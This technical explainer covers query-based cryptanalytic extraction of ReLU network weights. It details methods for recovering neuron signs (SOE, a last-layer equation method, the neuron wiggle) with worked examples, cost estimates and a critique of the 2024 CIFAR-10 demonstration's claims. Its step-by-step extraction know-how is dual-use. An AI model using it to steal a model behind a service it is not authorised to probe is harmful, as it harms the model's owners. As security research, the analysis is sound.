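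The attacker first measures the coefficients. At a critical point of neuron k, the second difference equals the coefficient times the absolute change in the neuron's value. The attacker can compute this absolute change from the recovered weights and divide the second difference by it to get the coefficient. The absolute value hid the neuron's sign in the signature step, but here it lets the attacker measure the coefficient without knowing the sign. To make the kink easy to measure, the attacker steps in the direction in which the neuron's value changes fastest.

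In the two-neuron example, (2, 5) is a critical point of the first neuron, and the output there is 1. A step of 0.1 along x₁ raises the output to 1.6, and the opposite step leaves it at 1, so the second difference is 0.6. The step changes p by 0.1, so the coefficient is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. For the second neuron, the attacker can use (2, 2), where the output is 10. The outputs on either side are 10.6 and 9.2, so the second difference is −0.2 and the coefficient is −2. SOE gave +2 for this neuron because the SOE entries also contain the neuron's sign, which the second difference does not include.

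The attacker then writes the signs as unknowns. Let e_k be the value of neuron k at x according to its recovered version. Let s_k be 1 if that version has the right sign and 0 if it has the wrong one. The output is

f(x) = Σ c_k [ s_k·ReLU(e_k) + (1 − s_k)·ReLU(−e_k) ] + b,

where the sum runs over all the neurons in the layer and b is the output bias. The attacker can compute both ReLUs, at least one of which is always zero. The only unknowns are b and the s_k, and the equation is linear in all of them. For a last hidden layer of d_r neurons, the attacker needs at least d_r + 1 inputs.

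The example has three unknowns, so three inputs are enough:

| Input | p | q | Output | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | −2 | 3 | 6s₁ − 4(1 − s₂) + b = 3 |
| (3, 2) | 2.5 | 1 | 16 | 15s₁ − 2s₂ + b = 16 |
| (0, 3) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 6(1 − s₁) − 2(1 − s₂) + b = −1 |

The solution is s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0 and b = 1, so the attacker keeps p, reverses q and also learns the output bias. SOE could not have combined these inputs because different neurons are active at each: both at the first input, only the first neuron at the second, and only the second neuron at the third.

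The attacker avoids a search over possible signs by solving for s₁ and s₂ as real numbers, without requiring them to be 0 or 1. The true signs satisfy the equations, which have only one solution, so the values found are zeros and ones.

### Cost and reach of the last-layer method

Measuring each of the d_r coefficients takes three queries, and setting up the equations takes another d_r + 1. For a network with one output, the total is 4d_r + 1 queries, or 1,025 for a layer of 256 neurons. Each further output adds its own bias as an unknown. The computing time is on the order of d_r·d³, where d is the larger of the input width and the layer width.

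This count assumes that the attacker already has a critical point for each neuron. Finding these points took most of the time in the experiments of Canales-Martínez and colleagues. The 784-128-1 network has only one hidden layer, which is both the first and the last, so they could try both methods on it. The last-layer method took 18.6 seconds, and SOE, which needs no critical points, took 6.8 seconds.

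The last-layer method works in some networks where SOE cannot. The 100-200^(3)-10 network has 200 neurons in every hidden layer and only 100 inputs, so no layer has enough degrees of freedom for SOE. Canales-Martínez and colleagues used the last-layer method to recover the 200 signs of its third hidden layer in 35.8 seconds. This network also had random weights.

The only restriction they mention is that the coefficients must be constant, but the layer's width also matters. Since ReLU(e) − ReLU(−e) = e, changing s_k from 0 to 1 changes the right-hand side by c_k·e_k. The e_k are linear functions of the previous layer's outputs, plus constants. If the last hidden layer is wider than the layer before it, some of the e_k are combinations of others, and the equations from a single output no longer have a unique solution. Additional outputs can make up for this because each provides equations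 with different coefficients for the same signs. In 100-200^(3)-10 the last two hidden layers are equally wide, so the problem doesn't arise.

Constant coefficients also help an attacker who doesn't know how many layers the network has. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* uses them to recognise the last hidden layer, since the coefficients stay fixed only there.

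### When zero is not exactly zero

In exact arithmetic, an inactive neuron's entry in c is zero. On a computer it comes out as a small number, so the attacker has to decide whether the true value is zero.

One cause is error in the recovered weights, which makes the coefficients of the equations slightly wrong. Another is the step size. In theory the steps can be as small as the attacker likes, but in practice they must be large enough for the change in the output to be much larger than the rounding error. A larger step may switch another neuron. In the SOE calculation at (3, 2), suppose the attacker replaces the first step with one of −1.5 along x₁. This raises v from −1 to 0.5 and switches the second neuron on, so the output falls by 10 instead of 9. The solution then has c₂ ≈ 0.22 instead of 0. The attacker would think the second neuron was active at (3, 2) and would keep q with the wrong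 sign.

To prevent this, Canales-Martínez and colleagues check that the network is linear over each step, which takes more queries than the d_i + 1 in the formula. They then treat every value below a small threshold as zero. This was sufficient for all the networks they studied, but they expect zero and nonzero values to be harder to tell apart in deeper networks, where errors in the weights can grow through more layers.

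The threshold must also be lower than every active neuron's entry, and some of these entries can be small. Their size depends partly on how the attacker has scaled the signatures. If p were a thousand times larger, c₁ would be 0.006 instead of 6. Scaling all the recovered weight vectors to the same length avoids differences that come only from the choice of scale.

Rounding error affects the last-layer method less, because the attacker knows that each s_k should be 0 or 1 and can correct a computed value of 0.03 to 0, or 0.96 to 1. This becomes unreliable for a neuron with a very small outgoing weight, because its s_k hardly changes the output and a tiny error can greatly change the computed value. But for the same reason, getting that neuron's sign wrong does little harm to the copy.

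The code for these attacks, Crypto-TII's *Sign Recovery Attack on ReLU-based Deep Neural Networks*, comes with a warning that the attacks may run into problems if the target model uses less than 64-bit precision. In the example network, the output is near 16, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 2 × 10^−6 apart. A step of 10^−6 along x₁ changes the output by 6 × 10^−6, only about three times that spacing. With 64-bit numbers the spacing is about 4 × 10^−15, so the attacker can measure the same change to about nine digits.

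## The neuron wiggle: finding one sign by repeated votes

SOE and the last-layer method do not recover the neuron signs in the third to seventh hidden layers of the 3072-256^(8)-10 network. For these layers, Canales-Martínez and colleagues use the neuron wiggle, which they present as their main result.

A wiggle is a small change in the values entering a layer. Freeze needs one that moves the target neuron and holds every other neuron in the layer still. The neuron wiggle lets the others move, as long as the target moves much further. A single test can then give the wrong answer, so the attacker repeats it at many critical points and takes the majority result. The method becomes less reliable with fewer degrees of freedom but, unlike SOE, has no minimum below which it stops working.

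### One vote, step by step

Suppose the attacker has fully recovered every layer before layer i and wants the sign of neuron j in that layer. Write Â_j for the neuron's recovered weights, which may have the wrong sign. One vote takes five steps:

1. Take a critical point x* of neuron j.
2. Compute the matrix F that carries small input changes near x* to the inputs of layer i. Project Â_j onto the directions that F can produce and scale the result to a tiny length. This is the wiggle δ.
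3. Solve FΔ = δ for the input change Δ.
4. Query the network at x*, x* + Δ and x* − Δ, and compute L = f(x* − Δ) − f(x*) and R = f(x* + Δ) − f(x*).
5. If |R| is larger than |L|, count a vote for the recovered sign. If |L| is larger, count a vote for the opposite sign.

The neuron's value is zero at x*, and according to the recovered weights, adding Δ raises it. The attacker's version of the neuron is therefore active at x* + Δ and inactive at x* − Δ. The real neuron passes its change on only where it is active, so the side with the larger output change should be the active one.

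The projection in step 2 is necessary because the attacker can't produce every wiggle. Suppose the target neuron has the signature (1, 2, 2) and the third neuron of the previous layer is inactive at x*. The attacker wants to move the layer's input along (1, 2, 2), but the third coordinate is stuck at zero. If the other two can move freely, the closest available direction is (1, 2, 0). A wiggle of length 1 in that direction changes the neuron's value by √5, or about 2.24, compared with 3 along (1, 2, 2).

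As with SOE, the attacker has to check that the network is linear over each step, in this case on either side of x*. Foerster and colleagues also check for false critical points. If no neuron switches at x*, the output changes by the same amount in both directions, so they discard any point where the two changes differ by 10^−13 or less. A genuine wiggle typically changes the output by around 10^−9.

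### Choosing the direction without the sign

We can aim a wiggle at a neuron without knowing its sign, because the sign only affects which way along a line the wiggle points.

The target's value changes by the dot product of Â_j and δ. For a wiggle of a given length, this change is largest in size when δ is parallel to Â_j, or as close to parallel as the available directions allow. Replacing Â_j with −Â_j reverses δ and therefore Δ, but the attacker still queries the same three points. L and R swap, as do the sides on which the attacker's version is active and inactive, so the test identifies the same side as active either way.

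The attacker also uses the same recovered version of the neuron at every critical point, so all the votes refer to the same side of its boundary and can be added up.

No step uses the signatures of the other neurons in the layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* points out that this helps an attacker who doesn't know the layer's width. Guessing too many neurons doesn't affect the votes for the real ones, and the nonexistent neurons get random signs.

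### When a vote is wrong

Let e_k be the change in neuron k's value at x* + Δ and c_k its output coefficient. The target's contribution to the output is the signal,

S = c_j e_j,

and the other active neurons in the layer together contribute the noise,

N = Σ c_k e_k, summed over the active neurons other than j.

If the target is active at x* + Δ, the output changes by S + N there. At x* − Δ all the changes are reversed and the target's is blocked, so the output changes by −N. If the target is active on the other side, the same two sizes appear in the opposite places. Either way, the vote is right if

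|S + N| > |N|.

Squaring both sides gives S² + 2SN > 0. This always holds if the signal and the noise have the same sign. If they have opposite signs, it holds only if |S| > 2|N|, so the vote is wrong when the signal is less than twice as large as the noise. The factor of two arises because the signal must cancel the noise and still leave a remainder larger than the noise.

(Canales-Martínez and colleagues say that |L| and |R| can't be equal because the signal isn't zero. They would be equal if S were exactly −2N, but this practically never happens.)

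The attacker can't tell which votes are wrong. They know the signal S because it equals L + R, the same second difference that revealed the signature. But the noise is −L if the neuron is active at x* + Δ and −R if it is active at x* − Δ, so they can't work out the noise without knowing the sign. Both cases fit the slopes at any kink, and the vote goes to the one in which the other neurons contribute less. Foerster and colleagues also note that the attacker can't check the condition in practice, because there is no way to isolate the other neurons' contributions.

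### Three votes in a small network

Take a network with two inputs and three first-layer neurons, whose values before the ReLU are

u = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 25, v = x₁ and w = x₂.

Two second-layer neurons have the values

p = 2·ReLU(u) + ReLU(v) − 2·ReLU(w) + 7 and

q = −ReLU(u) − 2·ReLU(v) − 2·ReLU(w) + 15,

and the output is ReLU(p) + ReLU(q). The attacker wants the sign of u and has recovered the version x₁ + (4/3)x₂ − 25/3, which has the right sign. Neither Freeze nor SOE can find this out, because two inputs give too few degrees of freedom for three neurons.

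The wiggle points along (3, 4) and has length 0.1, so Δ = (0.06, 0.08). It changes u by 0.5, v by 0.06 and w by 0.08.

At the critical point (7, 1), p is 12 and q is −1, so the output is 12. It rises to 12.90 at x* + Δ and to 12.10 at x* − Δ. The output changes more on the side where the recovered version is active, so the vote is correct.

At (3, 4), p is 2 and q is 1, so the output is 3. It rises to 3.12 at x* + Δ and to 3.38 at x* − Δ. This time the larger change is on the inactive side, so the vote is wrong. This happens because the second-layer neuron q is now active, which lowers the output coefficient of u from 2 to 1 and makes the noise almost four times as large.

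| Critical point | Coefficients of u, v, w | Signal | Noise | R | L | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 1) | 2, 1, −2 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | right |
| (3, 4) | 1, −1, −4 | 0.50 | −0.38 | 0.12 | 0.38 | wrong |
| (1, 5.5) | −1, −2, −2 | −0.50 | −0.28 | −0.78 | 0.28 | right |

At (7, 1) the noise opposes the signal, but the signal is ten times as large. At (3, 4) the vote is wrong because the signal is only 0.50 and would have to exceed 0.76. At (1, 5.5) only q is active, and the signal and the noise have the same sign, so the vote must be correct. The attacker doesn't see the coefficient, signal and noise columns. They see two votes for the recovered sign and one against, so they keep it.

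### From votes to a confidence level

The majority vote is right here because different second-layer neurons are active at each critical point, which changes the output coefficients. Canales-Martínez and colleagues call this output randomization. In larger networks, the other active neurons in the target's own layer also change, as do the directions the attacker can reach. Some critical points may have unfavourable coefficients, but most should not.

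The attacker therefore tests s critical points and counts the votes for each sign. The confidence level α is the majority's share of the votes. It is 1 if all the votes agree and close to 0.5 if they are almost evenly split. For the neuron in the example it is 2/3.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested 200 critical points per neuron. In the seventh hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network, some neurons had votes of 200 to 0, for a confidence level of 1. Others had votes of 165 to 35 (0.825) or 125 to 75 (0.625). One neuron had a vote of 113 to 87 for the wrong sign, a confidence level of 0.565.

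They describe an attacker who accepts a sign only if its confidence level is above a threshold α₀, and otherwise leaves it undecided and may test more critical points. In the experiments, they set the threshold for each layer so that the least confident 10% of neurons fell below it, then analysed those neurons again. Foerster and colleagues later found that correctly recovered neurons typically had confidence levels above 0.75, while the wrong ones averaged 0.64. A low level is thus a useful warning, but the level isn't the probability that the sign is right, and many signs with a level near 0.5 are correct.

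The attacker can also use confidence levels to decide which signs to doubt first. If every wrong sign is among the ten least confident, the attacker can try all 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of those ten and test each one against the next layer. If even one wrong sign ranks 100th from the bottom, the same procedure takes up to 2^100 attempts. Tang and colleagues therefore judge a voting method by both the number of errors it makes and the rank of its most confident error.

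### Why several outputs help

If the network has several outputs, L and R are lists of numbers, and the attacker compares their Euclidean lengths. Adding a second output, ReLU(p) − ReLU(q), to the small network corrects the wrong vote that the first output gave at (3, 4). The second output changes by 1.68 at x* + Δ and by −0.18 at x* − Δ, and with both outputs included, the lengths are about 1.68 and 0.42.

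The signal and the noise are now vectors with one entry per output. The same squaring as before shows that the vote is wrong only if

S · N < −½‖S‖²,

which means that the noise must point against the signal with a component more than half as long as the signal itself. With one output, noise can only point with the signal or against it. With ten outputs, most of it is likely to be roughly perpendicular to the signal, where it can't change the result.

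### How strong the signal is

Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate the sizes of signal and noise for a network with random weights. The layer has n neurons, each with a weight vector of n entries and length 1. They also give the wiggle length 1, since its length affects signal and noise equally.

If the attacker has full control of the layer's input, the wiggle equals the target's weight vector and changes the target's value by 1. For any other neuron, the change is the dot product of two unrelated unit vectors. This is a sum of n terms of size about 1/n with random signs, so its size is about √n × 1/n = 1/√n, or 1/16 for 256 neurons. The squares of these n − 1 smaller changes add up to almost 1, so together they are about as large as the target's change.

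*Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes this estimate as a comparison of two vectors. On the active side, the vector of changes that the layer passes on has one large entry and many small ones, and its length is about √2. On the inactive side, the large entry is zero and the length is about 1. The later layers usually, but not always, turn the longer vector into the larger output change.

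With fewer degrees of freedom, the attacker can only use the part of the target's weight vector that lies in the available directions. Projecting a random unit vector from n dimensions onto d of them leaves a length of about √(d/n). The signal shrinks to this size while the noise stays the same, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about

√(d/n).

For 68 degrees of freedom and 256 neurons, this is √(68/256) ≈ 0.52, so the attacker has lost almost three quarters of the directions but only about half of the signal. The true ratio should be somewhat better, because the estimate measures the noise before it passes through the layer's own ReLUs, which block the changes in roughly half of the other neurons.

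A simple model shows what a ratio of 0.52 means for the votes. Suppose that signal and noise vary independently between critical points and that both are normally distributed around zero. With one output, a vote is then wrong with probability

arctan(2/r) / π,

where r is the signal-to-noise ratio. For r = 1 this is 35%, and for r = 0.52 it is 42%. A vote that is right 58% of the time is worth little on its own, but the majority of 200 such votes is right almost 99% of the time. If the network has ten outputs with independent coefficients, a single vote is wrong only about 22% of the time.

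In this model, the number of votes needed for a given reliability is roughly proportional to n/d, so halving the degrees of freedom about doubles the number of votes. This is why the method can work on layers where SOE has far too few equations.

The model treats all neurons alike, but real neurons differ. If every vote had a 22% chance of being wrong, a result of 200 to 0 or 113 to 87 would essentially never occur, yet both occurred in the same layer. The signal is strong at almost every critical point for some neurons and weak almost everywhere for others.

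### Queries and computing time

Each vote takes three queries, so a layer of d_i neurons takes

3·s·d_i

queries. With s = 200 and 256 neurons this is 153,600, about 600 times as many as the 257 that SOE needs. The formula leaves out the queries for finding critical points and for checking linearity. Foerster and colleagues count five queries per vote in their implementation.

The computing time is mostly linear algebra on the attacker's own machine. Projecting the signature and solving for Δ takes on the order of d³ operations, where d here stands for the larger of the input width d_0 and the layer width d_i. The attacker does this for s critical points of each of d_i neurons, which gives

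s·d_i·d³

operations per layer. Canales-Martínez and colleagues use this form in their experiments, and Foerster and colleagues repeat it. In the description of the algorithm, however, the 2024 paper gives s·d_i³, both for a single neuron and for the whole layer. Both can't be right, and this form also ignores the input width. For 3,072 inputs, 256 neurons and 200 votes, s·d_i·d³ is about 1.5 × 10^15, and s·d_i³ is about 400,000 times smaller. Both are polynomial, so the inconsistency doesn't affect the comparison with a search over 2^256 sign combinations.

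To test how the time grows with the number of inputs, Canales-Martínez and colleagues recovered neurons in the third layer of networks with random weights, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and between 256 and 3,072 inputs. The time per neuron rose from 37 to 114 seconds, about a threefold increase for twelve times as many inputs. They call this growth approximately cubic, but purely cubic growth would have multiplied the time by 1,728. These figures fit a cubic term only if most of the time at small input widths is spent on other work.

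### Where the votes are unreliable

Expansion weakens the signal because it makes d small compared with n. Moderate expansion does little harm. The 100-200^(3)-10 network has twice as many neurons per hidden layer as inputs, so the ratio is about 0.71. Canales-Martínez and colleagues used the wiggle on its first two hidden layers and recovered all 400 signs, including those with confidence levels near 0.5, in 16 to 19 seconds per neuron. But if a layer has 100 times as many neurons as the attacker has degrees of freedom, the ratio falls to 0.1. In the simple model with one output, the attacker would then need about 5,000 votes per neuron to match the reliability that 200 votes give at a ratio of 0.52. Canales-Martínez and colleagues warn that the method may fail if one hidden layer is much wider than the input or the narrowest hidden layer.

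Two neurons with nearly parallel weight vectors can cause wrong votes at any width. If we add a neuron with weights (3.1, 3.9) to the small network, the wiggle that changes u by 0.5 changes the new neuron by 0.498. If the new neuron is active and its output coefficient is the negative of u's, it cancels almost the whole signal on u's active side and produces a large output change on the inactive side, so the vote will usually be wrong. If the two coefficients have the same sign, the new neuron makes a correct vote more likely.

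Foerster and colleagues tested the effect of such neighbours on two neurons in a 784-32^(8)-1 network trained on handwritten digits. They altered the weights to move each neuron closer to its neighbours or further away. The votes gave the wrong sign when the neurons were close to their neighbours and the right sign when they were far away. Confidence was high in both cases, so a high confidence level doesn't rule out an error.

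Nearly parallel neurons are common in narrow layers. Two random weight vectors with 256 entries are almost always close to perpendicular. With eight entries, about 4% of pairs are so well aligned that a wiggle aimed at one neuron moves the other at least 70% as far. Each neuron in a layer of eight has seven neighbours, so more than a fifth of the neurons have at least one this well aligned. Liu and colleagues ran the wiggle on a 784-8^(8)-1 network and recovered 44 of the 56 signs in layers two to eight, with between five and eight correct in each layer. Random guessing would get about 28.

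In the last hidden layer, the output coefficients are fixed, so moving to another critical point can't improve them. If a neuron's outgoing weight is much smaller than the others', its signal is weak everywhere. Canales-Martínez and colleagues say that the sign of a neuron with bad coefficients in this layer will always come out wrong, so they prefer the last-layer method here. Their claim is probably too strong, since the noise still depends on which other neurons are active, but the votes may be no better than chance.

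Experiments with a different activation function, PReLU, suggest how much the method depends on changing coefficients. A PReLU multiplies negative values by a learned slope instead of replacing them with zero. Chen and colleagues used the wiggle on PReLU networks with two hidden layers and one output. In a 196-100-100-1 network, it got 14 of the 100 signs wrong in the first hidden layer and 28 in the second. It usually made more errors in networks whose slopes were all above 0.9. Raising the number of critical points to 2,000 and 4,000 on two of these networks did not correct any of the wrong signs.

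Chen and colleagues attribute this to the signal that leaks through on the negative side, which makes the two output changes more similar. But leakage alone doesn't make a vote more likely to be wrong. If the slope is t, the output changes by S + N on one side and by −(tS + N) on the other, and the vote is right whenever |S| > 2|N| / (1 + t), which is easier to satisfy than the ReLU condition. A more likely reason is that a slope close to 1 makes the later layers almost linear. The output coefficients then hardly change between critical points, so a neuron with unfavourable coefficients tends to get the same wrong vote each time.

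## The CIFAR-10 demonstration of 2024

Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested their three methods on networks with random weights and on one larger network that they had trained to classify photographs. They ran most of the tests on a server with a graphics processor, but the attacks make little use of it, and the researchers expect similar running times on most personal computers.

### Networks with random weights

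Carlini and colleagues had trained their small test networks on random data, which can give erratic results. To avoid this, Canales-Martínez and colleagues set random weights directly. Their networks are convenient targets because every neuron switches often, which makes its critical points easy to find.

| Network | Hidden layer | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | 1 | SOE | 6.8 s for the layer |
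| 784-128-1 | 1 | last-layer method | 18.6 s for the layer |
| 100-200^(3)-10 | 1 | neuron wiggle | 16.3 s per neuron |
| 100-200^(3)-10 | 2 | neuron wiggle | 18.8 s per neuron |
| 100-200^(3)-10 | 3 | last-layer method | 35.8 s for the layer |
| 256-256^(8)-10 | 3 | neuron wiggle | 37 s per neuron |
| 3072-256^(8)-10 | 3 | neuron wiggle | 114 s per neuron |

The times for SOE and the last-layer method are for a whole layer, while those for the wiggle are for a single neuron. In the 100-200^(3)-10 network, the wiggle would take 54 minutes for the first hidden layer and 63 minutes for the second if it processed the neurons one at a time. The last-layer method took about half a minute for a layer of the same width, but it can't be used on the first two hidden layers.

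The last two rows show the networks with the fewest and the most inputs in the series where the time tripled while the number of inputs grew twelvefold. Canales-Martínez and colleagues timed only some of the third-layer neurons in these networks.

### The trained network

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and frogs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues trained a 3072-256^(8)-10 network on 50,000 of them with ordinary settings, and it classified 52.49% of the other 10,000 correctly. That is typical of fully connected ReLU networks, which reach about 53% on these images. Guessing would get 10%, and the best image classifier they cite gets 99.5%.

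The network has 1,249,802 parameters. The first hidden layer has 786,688 of them, or 63%, because each of its neurons has 3,072 incoming weights. The other seven hidden layers have 65,792 parameters each, and the output layer has 2,570. The eight hidden layers contain 2,048 neurons, so the attack must recover 2,048 signs.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues used SOE for the first two hidden layers, the neuron wiggle for layers three to seven and the last-layer method for layer eight. SOE took 16 seconds per layer and the last-layer method took 189 seconds. Both recovered every sign. The researchers list 266 queries for layer eight, one for each of the 256 signs and ten output biases. This count appears to leave out the three queries per neuron that measure the output coefficients and the search for critical points.

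The wiggle used 200 critical points per neuron and took about 234 seconds per neuron on average, twice as long as in the random network of the same size. Almost all the extra time went into finding critical points, which took around 110 seconds per neuron instead of 10. Canales-Martínez and colleagues attribute this to the trained network having fewer degrees of freedom and to neurons that are almost never active. A random line through the input space rarely crosses the boundary of a neuron that is inactive at nearly every input.

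In the detailed results for layer seven, computing and testing the wiggles took 83 or 84 seconds for each neuron listed, but the time needed to find the critical points varied from 128 to 597 seconds.

### Ten wrong signs

For comparison, Canales-Martínez and colleagues also ran the wiggle on the three layers where they had a better method. They treated a sign as doubtful if its confidence level was below the threshold in the table.

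| Hidden layer | Wrong signs out of 256 | Threshold | Mean time per neuron | Method chosen for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 1,121 s | SOE |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 185 s | SOE |
| 3 | 0 | 0.74 | 219 s | neuron wiggle |
| 4 | 0 | 0.74 | 295 s | neuron wiggle |
| 5 | 0 | 0.74 | 201 s | neuron wiggle |
| 6 | 0 | 0.75 | 269 s | neuron wiggle |
| 7 | 3 | 0.70 | 234 s | neuron wiggle |
| 8 | 4 | 0.77 | 384 s | last-layer method |

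The wiggle got ten of the 2,048 signs wrong, or about 0.5%. Seven of these errors are in layers where the attack uses SOE or the last-layer method, which made none. With the chosen method for each layer, only the three errors in layer seven remain. (When Liu and colleagues reran the wiggle on this network in 2026 with a limited budget of critical points, it got 15 signs wrong.)

Even three errors out of 2,048 matter, because an attacker can't peel off layer seven until all of its signs are right. It helps that all ten errors fell below the threshold, which put them among the least confident tenth of their layer, about 26 neurons. In layer seven, one wrong sign had won by only 105 votes to 95.

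An attacker can resolve these 26 doubtful signs by testing every combination, of which there are at most 2^26 (about 67 million). This is practical for a layer of 256 neurons, but it is not a polynomial-time method, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of doubtful neurons.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues prefer to test more critical points instead, which they say would fix all ten errors. Foerster and colleagues later disputed this claim. It is also hard to reconcile with the last hidden layer's fixed output coefficients. If small outgoing weights caused the four errors in layer eight, testing more points would probably produce the same errors.

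### Where the 30 minutes come from

In the abstract, Canales-Martínez and colleagues write that their techniques "require only 30 minutes on a 256-core computer". They estimated this figure for a parallel version of the attack. Each neuron takes an average of 234 seconds, or about four minutes. With one neuron on each core, a layer of 256 neurons would also take about four minutes. The attacker has to process the layers one after another, so eight layers would take about 32 minutes.

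This comes to about 137 core-hours, assuming that each timed run kept one core busy. A single core would need nearly six days.

The estimate assumes that the wiggle processed all eight layers at the same average speed. The total is lower for the methods actually chosen. Layers three to seven took an average of 244 seconds per neuron, or about 87 core-hours for their 1,280 neurons. The other three layers add less than four minutes altogether, so the attack would take about 24 minutes on 256 cores. If the wiggle had to process every layer, the slow first layer would raise the total to about 48 minutes.

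The estimate is too low because it uses averages. If each core handles one neuron, the layer is finished only when the slowest neuron is. In layer seven, three quarters of the neurons took no more than 227 seconds, but the slowest took 684, so the layer would take more than eleven minutes instead of four. If all five wiggle layers had a neuron this slow, the attack would take about an hour. The attacker could avoid most of the delay by having idle cores help search for the slow neuron's critical points, since these searches are independent.

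All these times are for a network that the attacker can query without delay. The five wiggle layers need 768,000 queries at three per vote, plus more to find critical points and check linearity. Against a remote service, response time could therefore matter more than the number of cores.

### Operations compared with guesses

The formula s·d_i·d³ gives about 1.5 × 10^15 operations per layer for the wiggle, or about 2^50, which fits the measured times reasonably well. At 234 seconds per neuron, 256 neurons take about 60,000 core-seconds, so each core would be doing about 25 billion operations per second, a plausible rate for a modern processor. The formula leaves out constant factors, so the agreement can only be rough.

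The 2020 search would need up to 2^256 guesses for each layer that Freeze can't handle. Dividing this by 2^50 gives 2^206, but that ratio understates the difference because testing a guess takes far more than one operation. Each test requires checking a system of equations with 257 unknowns.

With a gap this large, it matters little whether the attack takes 24 minutes or an hour. Even if the estimate were a thousand times too low, the attacker would recover the signs in about three weeks.

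### The signatures were given

The 30 minutes cover only the recovery of the signs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues assume that the attacker already has every neuron's signature. In the experiments, they supplied the signatures and used the attack to find the signs. They did not extract the network's 1.2 million parameters from queries.

The 2,048 signs take up 256 bytes, while the full set of parameters takes up about 10 megabytes at 64-bit precision. The attack started with all of these parameters except those of the output layer, with each neuron's parameters known up to a common factor.

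The signs were worth studying separately because searching for them was the part of the 2020 attack that took exponential time. If the signature step works in every layer, replacing the search with a polynomial-time method makes the whole attack polynomial. But Carlini and colleagues had only shown that the signature step works in networks with up to three hidden layers, and Liu and colleagues later argued that it could not have recovered the deeper signatures of the CIFAR-10 network.

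Supplying the signatures also makes the signs easier to recover, because it removes the errors that build up from layer to layer in a real extraction. The experiment therefore can't show how serious these errors would be at layer seven.

The paper's wording is inconsistent. It clearly states the assumption that the signatures are known when it defines the problem, and elsewhere it describes the experiment as a "practical sign-recovery attack". But the abstract says that the techniques extract "all the real-valued parameters" of a network and presents the CIFAR-10 result as a demonstration of this, without mentioning the assumption. The introduction says that 64-bit arithmetic was enough to "extract the full-sized CIFAR10 network". Someone who read only these two passages would reasonably conclude that the attack had extracted 1.2 million parameters in half an hour.

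Many later summaries repeat the broader claim. The security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted the abstract in a blog post, *Model Extraction from Neural Networks* (2024), and described the work as extracting "the weights inside a neural network". He called it "much more theoretical than practical" but didn't mention that the signatures were supplied.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), which shares authors with the earlier work, makes a stronger claim. According to its abstract, the attacks of 2020 and 2024 together demonstrated that an attacker can infer "all the weights and biases" with polynomially many queries and in polynomial time. However, the 2020 attack needed exponential time in the general case, and the 2024 experiments recovered only signs. Combining the two gives a polynomial-time attack in theory, but neither group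 had run it on a deep network.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) makes the same simplification, grouping the 2024 work with other polynomial-time attacks that "recover weights" from queries. It does note that these attacks need high-precision outputs and have only worked on fairly small or simple networks.

Liu and colleagues write that the 2024 team reported "successfully extracting the parameters" of the CIFAR-10 network, but add that the experiments took the signatures as given and were not end-to-end attacks. Foerster and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that the 30-minute figure applies only to recovering the signs, and that Canales-Martínez and colleagues had assumed the signature step would take comparatively little time.

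## A faster wiggle, and the finding that signs were no longer the slow step

Foerster and colleagues tested the assumption that the signature step takes little time. They put the 2020 signature step and the neuron wiggle into one program and timed both on the same networks. At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, they reported that the signature step now took most of the time and did not finish in deeper layers. They also made the wiggle 11 to 16 times faster, mainly by taking fewer votes.

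### One program for both steps

The two earlier attacks used different software. Carlini and colleagues wrote theirs in JAX, a numerical library, and queried the target network by multiplying matrices directly. Canales-Martínez and colleagues used TensorFlow and called its prediction function for every query. Foerster and colleagues moved everything to JAX without changing the wiggle's procedure or number of queries.

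The effect on the running time was large. These are their times for the second hidden layer of a 100-50^(2)-1 network trained on random data:

| Step | Software | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures, 2020 method | JAX | 206.65 s |
| Signs, 200 votes | TensorFlow | 844.72 s |
| Signs, 200 votes | JAX | 20.47 s |
| Signs, 15 votes | JAX | 1.82 s |

Switching the library to JAX made sign recovery 41 times faster, and cutting the number of votes made it another 11 times faster. In the two original programs, recovering signs took four times as long as recovering signatures, but in JAX, with the same 200 votes, it takes a tenth as long as recovering signatures.

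The TensorFlow times in the CIFAR-10 demonstration probably include some of this overhead too, but it should matter less there because it is a smaller part of each query when the network is large. In the smallest network that Foerster and colleagues timed, 10-5^(2)-1, the change of library raised the speedup in sign recovery from 41 times to about 190 times.

### Fifteen votes instead of 200

Foerster and colleagues varied the number of votes per neuron on several networks, from small ones trained on random data to a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. For many of these networks, the share of correct signs stopped rising at about 25 votes, but the gain beyond 15 was small, so the researchers chose 15.

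Confidence levels stabilised after about ten votes. They start out too high because a few votes can agree by chance, and a single vote always has a confidence of 1. A neuron whose votes are no better than coin tosses has an average confidence of about 0.60 after 15 votes and 0.53 after 200.

A simple calculation shows why extra votes help some neurons and not others. Suppose that each vote for a neuron is right with probability p, independently of the others. With three votes, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has the probability

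p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

This is 0.648 for p = 0.6 and 0.352 for p = 0.4, so two extra votes make the first neuron's sign more reliable and the second's less reliable.

The same holds for any odd number of votes. Going from 2m − 1 votes to 2m + 1 can change the result only if the majority is ahead by one vote and both new votes go against it. This may correct a wrong majority or overturn a right one. The first probability minus the second is

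C(2m − 1, m) · p^m · (1 − p)^m · (2p − 1),

where C(2m − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m votes out of 2m − 1. All the factors before the last are positive, so extra votes help only if p is greater than ½.

| Chance that one vote is right | Majority of 15 is right | Majority of 200 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5% | almost never |
| 0.40 | 21% | 0.2% |
| 0.45 | 35% | 8% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
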